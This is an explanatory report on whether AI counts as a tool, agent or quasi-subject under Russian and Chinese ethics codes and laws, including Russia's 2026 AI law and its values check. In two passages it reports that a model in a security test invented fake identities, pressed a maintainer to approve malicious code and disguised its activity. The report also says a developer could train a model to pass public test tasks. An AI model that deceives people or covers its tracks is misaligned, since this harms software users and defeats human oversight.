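# Tool, agent or quasi-subject: the status of AI in the ethics codes of Russia, China and other non-English-speaking countries

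## What does it mean to call a machine a tool, an agent or a quasi-subject?

An AI ethics code is a published set of principles for the people who build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Governments, industry associations, companies and professional bodies have issued hundreds of them, most since 2016. Russia's code and China's ethical norms both date from 2021. Principles such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human control tend to be similar from one country to the next. Codes also deal with who must answer when an AI system wrongly turns down a loan or misreads a scan, and whoever drafts that rule also takes a position on what the machine is. Drafters who always hold the bank or the hospital responsible treat the machine as equipment, while those who include the machine among the parties that must behave well treat it as more than equipment.

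Most drafters have treated AI as a tool. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) finds this view in the Chinese norms, the EU's AI Act, India's principles and the OECD and UNESCO recommendations. He regrets it because he wants advanced systems to have a limited legal status of their own.

### Three questions that come apart

People who argue about whether a machine could be a "person" are often arguing about three things at once.

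One question is whether the machine can act wrongly. A **moral agent** is a being that can have duties and be blamed for breaking them. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, ties moral agency to a capacity to deliberate about moral reasons and respond to them.

Another question is whether anyone can wrong the machine. A **moral patient** is a being whose own interests others must take into account. *Moral Status*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on bioethics, offers a useful test. Someone who smashes a working car for fun may wrong its owner but does not wrong the car. Obligations about how to treat a moral patient, by contrast, rest on that being's own interests. The chapter also argues that only sentient beings, those capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience, have interests. That claim is more controversial, and the test does not depend on it.

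The last question is whether the machine has **legal personality**, meaning that it can hold rights and duties in law, as humans and companies do. Russian and Chinese texts usually call something with this status a "subject of law" or a "civil subject".

A company, an infant and a dog each give a different set of answers.

A company has legal personality because it owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name. It is not a moral patient, since its bankruptcy may ruin people but does not hurt the company itself. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, sets out the old dispute over whether a company is a moral agent. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the intentions of many people into a decision that belongs to the company itself. Manuel Velasquez replied that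 actions always start with the members, and that a company has intentions only in an "as if" sense. Sometimes this "as if" is just an analogy, but sometimes an authority, often the law, declares that everyone is to treat the company as though it had intentions. A legislature could make the same declaration about software without taking any view of the software's inner life.

Kurki imagines an infant, Mari, who can own a house. Her representative can make contracts in her name and sue in her name if somebody injures her. She has legal personality and is plainly a moral patient, but nobody blames her for anything she does. Kurki calls her a passive legal person, in contrast to Solveig, an adult who runs her own affairs and is responsible for them.

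*Moral Status* treats a dog as a moral patient, and most people who object to kicking dogs seem to agree. Welfare statutes limit what an owner may do to a dog, but the owner can still sell it, and the dog cannot own anything or be a party to a contract or lawsuit.

| | Can it act wrongly? | Can others wrong it? | Can it hold rights and duties in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sane adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
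| Company | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Infant | No | Yes | Yes, through a representative |
| Dog | No | Yes, on most views | No |
| Hammer | No | No | No |

Courts sometimes conflate the capacity to hold rights with the capacity to bear duties. In 2014 a New York court refused legal rights to chimpanzees, reasoning that they cannot bear legal duties. Kurki points out that a rule that only duty-bearers can be legal persons would also exclude infants.

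### Tool, agent, quasi-subject

A **tool** is a thing whose effects the law or the code always attributes to the people or organisations that make or use it. Kurki compares such a machine to a hammer. He notes that lawyers who write about AI in commerce commonly distinguish between treating a system as a tool, whose actions count as those of its owner or operator, as a representative that makes deals on a company's behalf, much as a human sales agent would, and as a separate legal person.

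So "tool" describes where responsibility goes, not how clever the machine is. A system that runs a warehouse for a month without supervision can be a tool in the same sense as a hammer.

"Agent" is a more confusing term, because engineers use it for any software that takes a goal, chooses steps and carries them out on its own. Fourie cites an influential version of this less demanding idea, by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, which does not require the system to understand right and wrong. It has three criteria: the system and its surroundings act on each other, the system can change its own state without an outside prompt, and it can change the rules by which it does so.

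A recent incident shows the gap. During a security test that Fourie describes, an unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos 5, pursued its assigned goal by inventing several fake identities and trying to talk a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. By the engineers' standard, the model is clearly an agent. That standard does not settle whether it did wrong in the way a human con artist does, or who would have had to pay for any damage. Fourie observes that after similar incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody attributed the systems' unauthorised actions to anyone in particular, neither the company nor the developers who set up the test. A code's use of the term "AI agents" therefore implies nothing about duties or blame.

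A **quasi-subject** is a machine with some but not all of the standing of a person, such as duties, membership of society or limited legal capacity. The law has treated some humans as partial persons before. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War were property for most purposes, yet criminal law held them liable as persons. Outlaws in medieval England and Sweden lost their rights, but nobody could own them.

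Kurki uses such cases against what he calls the orthodox view, on which anything that holds rights or duties, or can hold them, is a person and everything else is a thing. He sees legal personality instead as a bundle that includes the ability to own property, protection against being owned, access to the courts, the power to make contracts and liability for crimes. Adults hold nearly all of the bundle, infants hold a good part, and a machine could in principle hold one or two items. Kurki admits that this makes the boundary vague, because no particular item turns a quasi-subject into a full person. His view is still the better guide for reading ethics codes, because a drafter can easily give a machine a single duty and leave everything else with humans.

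### Four questions to put to a clause

These distinctions turn into four questions that a reader can ask of any code:

1. Whom does the clause address?
2. Who bears responsibility if things go wrong?
3. Does the machine itself owe any duty?
4. Does the clause protect any interest of the machine's own?

*Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a comparative study of AI ethics declarations, takes the distinction between roboethics and machine ethics from earlier literature. Roboethics concerns how people should act when they design, build and use AI, while machine ethics concerns how artificial moral agents should act. This distinction matches the question of whom a code addresses. A code that consists entirely of roboethics treats the machine as a tool.

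Take an invented clause:

> A hospital that uses an AI system to rank emergency patients shall appoint a doctor who can overrule the ranking, and shall compensate any patient harmed by a wrong ranking.

The clause applies to the hospital, and the hospital pays, while the system has no obligations. Only the patients' interests count. This makes the system a tool, and it would still be one if its ranking were far better than any doctor's.

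Now change the wording:

> An AI system that ranks emergency patients shall rank them fairly and shall compensate, from a fund in its own name, any patient it harms. The hospital shall not delete the system without a hearing.

The opening sentence addresses the system, gives it two duties and limits responsibility to its fund. Kurki notes that a machine that must pay compensation has to be able to own property and take part in transactions, so this single duty brings several other parts of the bundle with it, possibly more than the drafter wanted.

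The hearing is harder to interpret. It may be meant to preserve evidence for injured patients, like a ban on shredding medical records, in which case it protects no interest of the system's own. Or the drafter may have thought deletion would be bad for the system itself, in which case the clause treats it as a moral patient. The wording fits both readings, so a reader would have to find out why the drafter included it. On either reading the machine is a quasi-subject, because it has duties and money, but the hospital can still switch it off after the hearing, and nothing in the clause lets it sue, resign or make contracts freely.

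Real codes are seldom this clear, and their grammar is a poor guide to the status they give a machine. "AI systems shall be fair and transparent" has the machine as its subject, just as "lifts shall carry no more than eight people" has the lift, and nobody reads the second sentence as a duty on the lift. In most codes such a sentence is shorthand for a duty on the developer or the operator, which a reader can check by looking for the party that would receive the complaint.

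Even the wording of a statute can mislead readers about a machine's legal status. A Virginia statute gives small delivery robots on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". The philosopher David Gunkel takes this to mean that the robots now have rights. Kurki doubts it, because he thinks the sentence can be read as shorthand that saves the legislature from repeating the pedestrian rules. He also points out that, read literally, the same statute gives rights to bicycles. If a driver crushed one of the robots, he assumes, any compensation would go to its owner or a similar party. He calls Saudi Arabia's supposed grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia a marketing stunt, absent evidence that it had any legal effect.

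### What a code's wording is worth

Ethics codes are **soft law**, published rules with no punishment for breaking them. Legislatures pass statutes, courts apply them, and the state can enforce them with fines, damages or prison. If a code and a statute disagree about who is responsible for a machine, a court will follow the statute.

In *Ethical codes of AI development and use*, the Russian philosopher Savvina (2025) argues that people will break ethics codes more often than they break laws, because morality has no sanctions. She doesn't regard that as a defect in itself, since a code also declares values and sets a direction. She objects to codes that nobody could follow, and remarks that a code for military pilots would hardly forbid every action that might cause a death. Yet of the four AI documents she compares, the three international ones promise benefits to all humanity and avoid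 the subject of war, although armies already use AI to aim weapons. Only the Russian code deals with the problem, by limiting itself to civilian uses.

A code's wording is also weak evidence of what a state believes about machines, partly because some of its intended readers are abroad. Ignatyev (2022), writing at the Russian foreign ministry's university, argues in *AI Ethics in Focus on Interdisciplinary Research and Development of National Approaches* that Western research dominates the world's AI ethics documents and that Russia should promote its own approach internationally. He adds that ethical assessment procedures can become instruments of competition between products. A sentence about human dignity in a national code may therefore be a philosophical conviction, a diplomatic position or a sales argument, and readers cannot tell which from the text alone. If a code doesn't mention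 machine duties, its drafters may have rejected the idea or never thought of it.

*Ethics Without Teeth?* examined 54 declarations from 2017 to 2025, 45 of them national, and sorted such documents into three tiers by how they are enforced. Declarative texts list principles without accompanying legislation, an oversight body or a duty to report. Procedural ones add a practical instrument, such as Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whose 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions produce a score that determines which safeguards a system needs. Institutionalised ethics has legal force, as in the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Most of the 54 are declarative. The study is better on texts than on conduct. It also relied on a single researcher to record which principles each document contained, and its national lists include China, Japan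 and South Korea but not Russia.

The broadest recent figures on conduct are in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, which summarises the 2026 edition of an index of 135 countries. The centre, a South African think tank, hired a local expert in each country to look for evidence that the government was carrying out its AI frameworks, a term that covers laws as well as codes. The experts found such evidence in 55% of cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. Of 215 recent frameworks, 164 were non-binding.

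Companies' promises show a similar spread. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 firms on the eight commitments that the US government obtained from AI developers in 2023. Results were especially poor on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. The best firm scored 83.3% overall, even though it faced no threat of punishment, and the worst scored 13.3%. A reader could not have predicted this gap from the text of the commitments alone.

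Ethics codes sometimes become law. *Ethics Without Teeth?* traces principles of fairness, transparency and accountability from the OECD and UNESCO texts into binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. It attributes the change to political agreement among the member states, existing assessment methods and national authorities that can impose sanctions. A drafter's choice to call the machine a tool, or not to, may therefore carry over into a later statute.

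## What do Russia's code and AI law say the machine is?

Russia has had a voluntary ethics code for AI since October 2021 and a federal law on AI since July 2026. Both treat the machine as a tool. The code assigns all responsibility to people and organisations, and the law defines the largest models as computer programs. However, the law also provides for checking some models against "traditional values", and people do not usually think of tools as having values.

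### Who stands behind the code

The Russian technology industry produced the code, with some involvement from the state. Leading technology companies adopted it at a forum on AI ethics, after the Federation Council (the upper house of parliament) and the Civic Chamber, a consultative body, had discussed the draft. A commission administers the code, and the AI Alliance, an industry association, runs the commission's secretariat. The code's website, *AI Ethics Code*, lists the commission's members. The chairman, Andrey Neznamov, works at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank and major AI developer. Other members come from Yandex, mobile operators, universities and an analytical centre attached to the government. Many of the people who interpret the code therefore work for companies it is supposed to guide.

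Joining the code is voluntary. The code covers only civilian systems and only matters that Russian law does not already regulate, so its scope shrinks whenever parliament passes a law on a matter it covers. Members may have an advantage in getting support for AI projects, because those who award it can take membership into account.

An organisation that joins the code should appoint an AI ethics officer, preferably at once and otherwise within two months. The officer is responsible for implementing the code and is the contact for ethical questions. The organisation can also set up an internal ethics commission for disputed cases. The national commission handles applications, keeps a public register of members and has working groups on subjects such as health care, education and the courts. One group is responsible for assessing whether members comply, and anyone can report an unethical use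 of AI through the website. But the code contains no penalty for members that ignore it and no procedure for removing them from the register.

*From Principles to Practice* (2025), a promotional article from the Global Digital Forum, reports over 900 signatories by 2025, including more than 50 international companies as well as federal and regional government bodies. An undated counter on the code's website shows 1,294. These totals are weak evidence of changed practice. A single technology congress added 423 organisations when the total had only recently passed 400, and it is unlikely that so many had reviewed their AI systems before joining.

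The English version for foreign signatories differs slightly from the Russian original. The original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, calls for a "national school" of AI development and, in two places, for members to take account of national priorities. The English edition, *AI Ethics Code*, calls for an "international school" instead and omits the national priorities. These differences don't affect the machine's status, but they are what one would expect in a document that Russia also wants to promote abroad.

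### What clause 3.2 forbids

Clause 3.2 is the most relevant to AI's status. In the English edition, AI actors must not hand over "the right to responsible moral choice" to an AI system, and they must not make the system answerable for what follows from a decision. A person must always answer for everything that results from a system's operation.

"Right" is a poor translation of the Russian *polnomochiya*, which means powers or authority, such as those a manager delegates to a subordinate. The Russian clause is about people handing over a job that they ought to do themselves, but an English reader may think it refers to a right that the machine could come to hold.

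The Russian wording is the odder of the two on who must answer. Both the clause and its heading use *chelovek*, a human being, but a bracket in the clause says this may be a natural person or a legal entity. A company therefore counts as a human for this purpose. If a bank's software wrongly turns down a loan, the bank itself can answer for it, and no individual employee has to. The code encourages AI actors to work out which participants are responsible, according to their roles, but does not require them to.

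Clause 3.2 forbids people to delegate moral choices to AI systems, but leaves open whether a machine could ever make one. An ordinary tool would need no such ban, so the drafters presumably expected that people would be tempted to let AI systems decide and then blame the system. The clause rules out that excuse however capable the system is. It also excludes the "robot-agent", a machine with some legal capacity of its own, which a Russian draft law proposed in 2016.

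The list of AI actors supports the same reading. It names developers, customers, data providers, experts who measure or assess models, manufacturers, organisations that own and use AI systems, operators, and people who write regulations and standards. It ends with a catch-all for others whose actions can affect what an AI system does. The English edition calls these others "persons/entities", which could be stretched to include an AI agent that supervises another AI system. The Russian word, *litsa*, excludes such an agent because it is the ordinary legal term for natural and legal persons.

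Both editions nevertheless refer to the "decisions" and "actions" of AI systems. This is agency in the engineering sense, and both editions treat it as compatible with the rule that someone else is always responsible for what the system does.

### The four questions put to the code

The code addresses AI actors throughout, even in its clauses on the relation between people and machines. Under clause 1.2, they should preserve human autonomy and free will in decision-making. They should also predict, from the earliest stages of development, whether a system could damage people's cognitive abilities, and should not build systems designed to do so. The code mentions free will only as something humans have and technology could erode.

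Clause 2.5 encourages AI actors to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system when it affects their rights or critical areas of their lives, and to let them end the interaction whenever they like. This bears on the machine's status because it implies that people are entitled to know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and to end an interaction with a machine without giving a reason.

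Clause 3.2 places responsibility on a person or an organisation. Under clause 2.2, each actor's share should reflect its role in the system's life cycle, its actual influence on the damage and the extent of the damage.

The code places no duty on the machine itself. The closest it comes is clause 1.1, which says AI technologies "should promote or not hinder" the full realisation of human capabilities. But the clause refers to technologies "developed by Actors", so a complaint about an app that dulls its users' abilities would go to whoever made it.

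The code also does not protect any interest of the machine's own. Clause 2.7 requires AI actors to defend AI systems against unauthorised interference, but the purpose is information security, since a breach would harm users and developers. The code therefore treats AI as a tool on all four questions.

### Is the wording too vague to apply?

One criticism of the code is that an ethics officer could not apply much of it. Clause 2.4 prohibits any use, even testing, of an AI system "capable of purposefully causing harm" to people, their property or the environment. A coding agent that can delete files can harm property, so the clause, if read strictly, would ban a large share of today's AI agents. If read loosely, it would ban little except weapons, and the code does not cover military systems.

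Under Clause 2.3, AI actors are to prevent "morally unacceptable consequences" that they can reasonably predict. To find out what is morally unacceptable, they are to consult the code, which brings them back to the same general principles, or take the matter to an ethics commission.

Clause 1.4, on discrimination, is clearer but allows a broad exception. AI actors should verify that their algorithms and data do not lead to intentional discrimination. A parenthesis excludes cases where the actor has openly declared that its system treats groups of users differently based on characteristics such as nationality. Read literally, the exception means that a lender that announced it would score applicants by nationality would not be discriminating.

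The best defense of the code is that its drafters meant it as a framework. Its second part encourages the writing of methods, guidelines and checklists, and the commission has since issued recommendations on topics including self-driving cars, recommendation algorithms and digital copies of people. Health care also has a separate code. *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence*, edited by Neznamov (2024), is the most substantial addition and answers 42 ethical questions, with contributions from more than 90 experts. This defense works only if such guidance settles cases that the code leaves open, and the White Paper does so unevenly.

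It is at its most precise on digital imitations, meaning AI models of a person's appearance, voice or manner. Making one is acceptable on certain conditions:

- A living person must give explicit consent and understand who will see the imitation and for what purpose.
- For a dead person, relatives must consent. Relatives and friends may make a copy for their own use even if the dead person never agreed, though the White Paper wants psychologists to look at this further.
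- A broadcast must make it clear throughout that viewers are watching an imitation.
- Developers should warn users that they may become attached to it.

A company could apply these rules. They protect the person copied, the relatives and the audience, and treat the copy only as an object that somebody made. The White Paper puts the copy's "behaviour" in quotation marks and treats it as unethical to let people mistake that behaviour for the real person's. One of the psychologists it quotes worries that a chatbot of a dead relative sustains the illusion that the person is still alive and so keeps mourners from beginning to grieve.

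Neznamov and his contributors state that an AI system bears no responsibility for its recommendations because it is not a "subject". They reason similarly that a chatbot can produce the words of an apology but cannot really apologise, because it cannot intend to offend anybody. They say the developer or owner should apologise instead, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay repeated abuse that users had taught it.

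The contributors differ on whether to rule out moral agency for AI permanently. One writes that demanding ethical behaviour of AI is like demanding it of a hammer. Another reports a lively debate about the conditions under which a future, more general AI could be a moral agent, and says only that current technology does not justify attributing conscious intentions to AI.

The White Paper's position on developers is more troubling. In its example from medicine, sector legislation normally settles the legal position. Ethically, the developer is at fault for hiding known errors, failing to correct malfunctions or giving too little information about risks. A developer that has clearly explained the risks and limits to doctors usually bears no ethical responsibility for the consequences. To support this, the White Paper cites researchers who think it unfair to hold developers responsible for AI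 systems that work autonomously. The machine's autonomy therefore reduces the developer's responsibility without making the machine responsible, which leaves the rest to the doctor and the hospital. This is consistent with clause 3.2, since somebody is still responsible. But the White Paper's chief editor works for Sberbank and its scientific editor for Yandex, and both companies develop AI, so readers have reason to doubt that its position is neutral.

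The White Paper also shows how permissively clause 3.2 can be read. Where legislation allows it, the White Paper would let AI independently decide a small class of court cases, such as undisputed claims and small claims on written evidence, on the grounds that these need no assessment of anybody's personality or state of mind. In effect, it reads "responsible moral choice" narrowly, so that a routine tax demand involves none. Yet it also recommends that a judge or another specialist review and approve every solution that AI proposes, which is hard to reconcile with independent decisions. In a more cautious pilot project in the Belgorod region, magistrates in three districts use AI to prepare orders for the collection of property, transport and land taxes.

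The White Paper's guidance weakens clause 2.5 of the code, which recommends telling users when they are dealing with AI in critical areas of life. It accepts that disclosure is unnecessary where the use of AI is obvious or irrelevant, as in a navigation app. It also suggests that drawing attention to AI may be undesirable in urgent services such as medical appointments, since patients might then distrust the service, yet health is surely one of the critical areas the clause covers. The White Paper does insist that a user who asks should get an honest answer.

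### The central bank's more practical code

In July 2025 the Bank of Russia, which is both the central bank and the financial supervisor, sent financial firms its own code, *Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке*. The code treats AI the same way as the national code does. It addresses organisations, gives AI no duties, and says each firm should name a person or department responsible for managing AI risks. Unlike the national code, it also lists things that a customer can ask for.

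If a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan, some person or company must answer for the refusal under the national code, but the code does not set out what the applicant can do next. The Bank of Russia recommends that the lender tell customers about its use of AI unless this is obvious, let them deal with an employee instead, and have an employee reconsider the model's decision on request. The lender should also explain what a customer has to do to get a decision from the AI system, but may withhold this if it has good reason to think that explaining it would make the system less effective.

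The bank's code is also stricter on discrimination. It recommends that firms ignore nationality, language, race, political membership and religion when they make decisions with AI, and makes no exception for firms that openly say they use these criteria. Employees should control the decisions of systems that the firm rates as high-risk. They should also be able to take over important functions when the AI is unavailable, a provision that treats AI much like any other equipment that can break down.

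All of this is still advice. In the Bank of Russia's *Five principles for using AI* (2025), Stanislav Korop, then acting head of its financial technology department, called soft regulation the most suitable option at the current stage. The bank still held this view in May 2026, when it published *AI in finance* (2026) after a discussion with the industry. A bank will probably take its supervisor's advice more seriously than an industry association's, but the applicant still can't enforce it.

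### A program with a billion parameters

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the AI law on 8 July 2026. The president then signed it, and the official legal portal published it on 26 July. In the Duma's report, *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), its speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, describes the law as a framework for which the government must write detailed rules. The law introduces a basic definition of AI into Russian legislation. Some of it took effect on 1 September 2026, and the provisions on developers, sovereign and national models, and labelling take effect on 1 March 2027.

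An early version of Russia's AI law covered the whole AI market. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a briefing by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, explains that parliament narrowed the law to large foundation models and dropped an article that divided liability among the parties.

According to the firm, a large foundation model is software meant to do intellectual work at least as well as humans. It learns from data, and it finds patterns, supplies information, makes decisions or produces forecasts to pursue "objectives defined by a person". It must also have at least 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), suit many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) describes the category as programs for electronic computers.

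Parliament thus accepted that a machine may outdo humans at intellectual work, but still classed it as a program, like a spreadsheet. The size threshold doesn't mark a change of status either, since a model with a billion parameters can run on a phone.

The part of the definition about "objectives defined by a person" is harder to apply, because AI agents choose many intermediate steps themselves. The Anthropic model that invented fake identities during a security test did so while pursuing a goal that people had assigned. The definition is based on what the software is intended to do, so the sensible reading is that a model remains a program in the law's sense when it misbehaves. Otherwise, a model would fall outside the law as soon as it pursued a goal nobody had given it, which is when a regulator would most want the law to apply.

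The law places duties only on people and companies. Only a company or an individual entrepreneur can be a developer, and the specific obligations for developers apply only to those of "sovereign" or "national" models. They must take measures to keep the model secure, set rules for operating it and maintain technical documentation that lets others judge whether it is safe to use. Anyone who provides a large model must tell users who owns the rights to what they create with it. People who make audio or video with a model have the right to label it as AI-generated, and large platforms must give them the means to do so, but they don't have to label it. The law therefore does not turn clause 2.5 of the ethics code into a general obligation.

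### Testing a program's values

A sovereign model is one that a Russian company developed at every stage and can reproduce from scratch, including its training. A national model may contain open-source components if a Russian company determines its essential characteristics. For either label, Russians or Russian public bodies must control the developer, and the model must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. The model also needs official confirmation that it complies with Russian legislation and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". President Putin made these values state policy in a decree, *Указ Президента РФ от 09.11.2022 N 809* (2022). They include human life, dignity, patriotism, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material.

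Developers do not have to apply for either label. BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) reported in August that passing the check opens access to state support and public procurement. The government may also reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models, and is considering this for government information systems and critical infrastructure. In practice, a company that wants such customers has to go through the check.

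The digital ministry drafted the implementing rules in November 2026, together with specialists from the industry, as part of a wider package that Ведомости's *Минцифры разработало правила для развития ИИ* (2026) covered. The television channel TV Rain described the rules for the values check in Дождь's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). They are still a draft, with 1 March 2027 as the planned starting date, and they work as follows:

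1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and number of parameters, and confirms that its servers are in Russia.
2. It gives unlimited access to the model's programming interface to the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences.
3. The institute puts test tasks to the model and compares the answers with reference data. It may use other neural networks as evaluators.
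4. The federal budget pays for the examination.

This check is mostly consistent with calling the model a program. States have long inspected the moral content of textbooks and films without assuming that the works themselves have a conscience. The draft rules likewise test a model's answers. If the answers are wrong, the developer doesn't get the label it wanted, and nobody blames the model. By the four questions, the machine is still a tool under this check.

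A model differs from a textbook because no inspector can read everything it will produce. The institute has to infer how the model tends to respond from a sample of its answers, much as an interviewer assesses a job applicant. That inference may be poor, because under the draft the test tasks will be public and the institute will update them at most once a year. A developer could therefore train a model to pass them without changing much else about it. Unlimited access would help only if the examiners also asked their own questions.

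Using neural networks as evaluators may also conflict with the ethics code. Clause 3.2 forbids handing responsible moral choice to AI systems, and a network that judges whether an answer respects mercy or patriotism is doing something very like moral assessment. The institute could meet this objection by having its staff review the scores and take responsibility for the verdict. If they merely approved whatever the evaluator produced, the state would be breaking the Russian industry's code.

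The values check is also somewhat at odds with the law's definition. According to Дождь, Putin has argued that a model trained on "foreign values" quietly suggests them to its users, and that Russia must therefore control the behaviour of its own models. A user who asks such a model for help with an essay may get a moral outlook along with it. The user did not set that as an objective, and the developer may not have either, since a model can absorb an outlook from its training data. Such effects do not make the model more than a program, but anyone who takes Putin's concern seriously has to accept that "objectives defined by a person" describes only part of what these programs do.

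## What do China's codes say the machine is?

Chinese official documents treat AI as a tool, much as Russian ones do. They place duties on people and organisations, and since 2021 they have required that AI always remain under human control. Unlike Russia's code, two of them also call for harmony between humans and machines. Some scholars take this as a sign that Confucian culture distinguishes less sharply between humans and machines.

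### Four documents, from an academic initiative to a diplomatic paper

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and leading universities, state research institutes and an industry alliance endorsed the text the same day. The *Principles* were presented as an initiative and are not binding.

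Its 15 principles are for people who develop, use and govern AI. One of them, "Harmony and Cooperation", is about cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions rather than between humans and machines, and is partly meant to avoid a "malicious AI race". Zeng explained it that way in Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), where he hoped that institutions and countries would achieve "harmony and optimal symbiosis". A year later he used the phrase more broadly, in slides that refer to optimising symbiosis for a "Human-AI Society" (Zeng, 2020). His separate principles for living with AI go further.

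The first document from a state body followed on 17 June 2019, when an expert committee published eight governance principles with no penalties attached. According to New America's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019), the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee that March to research policy recommendations. Zeng was one of its seven members, and two others came from the companies JD.com and Megvii. The first principle, "harmony and friendliness", includes a call to promote harmony between humans and machines.

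The Chinese heading in *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) does not specify who should be friendly to whom. The English version in the state newspaper China Daily, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), uses the heading "Harmony and Human-friendly". In that version, AI is supposed to be friendly to people, but people have no corresponding duty to AI.

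The same committee issued the Ethical Norms, the closest Chinese counterpart to Russia's code, on 25 September 2021. Their 25 articles took effect on publication, and the committee interprets them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, translated them as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) and noted that they contain no enforcement method or punishments. Ministries, companies and universities may write more specific rules based on them.

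The position paper on ethical governance is a diplomatic document, which China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted on 16 November 2022 to a meeting in Geneva of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Xinhua, 2022). It recommends that governments require developers to keep AI "always under the control of humans", in the English text reproduced by the policy database AGORA (*Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance*, 2022). It also recommends that developers avoid using technologies too early if they could have serious consequences. The recommendations don't mention harmony between humans and machines, but this proves little because such a phrase would be unlikely at an arms-control meeting.

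### Control and responsibility in Article 3

Article 3 of the 2021 Norms sets out six basic requirements. The fourth is to guarantee that humans can make their own decisions. They may choose whether to accept an AI service, and they may leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time.

The Chinese original, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), gives these rights to *renlei*, humankind, rather than to the user. A literal reading would let any customer halt a bank's lending model for everybody. Later articles suggest a more sensible division, in which the customer can opt out and the bank can stop the model. Under Article 16, suppliers should offer users a simple way to opt out of AI, and under Article 17 they should be ready to help the relevant parties intervene in a system.

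The English translations differ on whether the stop is permanent. CSET's uses "terminate", while AGORA's version of the *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) uses "suspend". "Suspend" is closer, because in Chinese legal writing the word for a permanent end sounds the same but has a different first character. Under either translation, nothing in the Norms protects a system from deletion.

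The AGORA translation also requires "meaningful human control", a phrase used in the debate on autonomous weapons, where it is meant to rule out control by a person who merely approves whatever the machine proposes. The translator added "meaningful". The Chinese text requires control at all times but does not define adequate control.

The fifth requirement concerns responsibility. Humans are "the ultimately responsible entities" in CSET's translation and "the ultimate liable subjects" in AGORA's. The original Chinese wording matters here because readers could draw different conclusions about the machine's status from the two translations.

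### "Subject", "entity" and "people-centered"

Both "entity" and "subject" translate *zhuti* (主体), literally "main body". In philosophy, a *zhuti* is a subject that knows and acts, as opposed to an object. In law, it is a holder of rights and duties. In ordinary policy writing, it can be any participant, such as a company in a market. The Norms combine it with *zeren*, which covers responsibility, duty and liability, so a *zeren zhuti* is the party held responsible for something. The Chinese phrase is an ordinary administrative one, though the translation "liable subjects" makes it sound like a theory of legal personality.

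Two other uses of *zhuti* in the Norms suggest that a machine cannot be one. Article 7 protects the rights of the relevant *zhuti*, then forbids officials to infringe the interests of "natural persons, legal persons and other organizations", a list that does not include software. In Article 17, the relevant *zhuti* intervene in AI systems, so the systems are what the *zhuti* act on.

The word "ultimately" does not strictly exclude some lesser responsibility on the machine's part, since an employer can be ultimately responsible for a mistake that is also an employee's fault. Russia's code rules this out by forbidding people to delegate responsibility to AI systems. The Chinese Norms instead call for clear responsibilities among "interested parties" and for people not to evade their own. They never discuss the possibility that a machine bears some lesser responsibility.

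*Renlei* (humankind) is also an awkward term, since it does not naturally cover companies. But the Norms apply to companies, so companies must be able to bear the responsibility that Article 3 assigns to humans. The Russian code also extends human responsibility to companies, but does so explicitly, in brackets.

"People-centered" translates *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), "to take people as the root". Chinese leaders used the phrase for economic and social policy long before they applied it to AI, so it was not coined to rank people above machines. *Ren* can mean one person or people in general. Article 3 then prioritizes the public interest, which suggests the collective sense. A European reader who takes "people-centered" as a promise to put the individual first is probably misreading it.

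### Harmony and the four questions

The first requirement, on human welfare, includes a phrase that CSET translates as "human-computer harmony and friendliness". It comes between the priority of the public interest and improvements to people's livelihoods. The AGORA version omits "friendliness". Chinese engineers also use *youhao*, "friendly", for an interface that is easy to use, so the drafters may have meant little more than machines that people find comfortable to live and work with. If they meant something closer to friendship, it would be an odd kind, because people may stop interacting with the machine or switch it off at any moment.

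The Norms largely match Russia's code on the four questions from the start of this report. The Norms address natural persons, legal persons and other institutions, including the officials who make AI policy and even ordinary consumers, who should learn to use AI properly and report security flaws. They place responsibility on people and organisations but, unlike the Russian code, give no criteria for dividing it.

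Under China's codes, the machine owes no duties. The 2019 Principles were less careful about this, since they call on AI to "promote green development" and on AI systems to keep improving their own transparency. Taken literally, this wording gives duties to the software itself. In 2021 the committee made transparency a task for the people who design, build and apply algorithms. It was probably writing more precisely rather than changing its view of machines.

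The Norms also do not protect any interests of the machine itself. Article 12's call for systems that can resist interference concerns technical security, as does the Beijing Principles' mention of safety "for the AI system itself".

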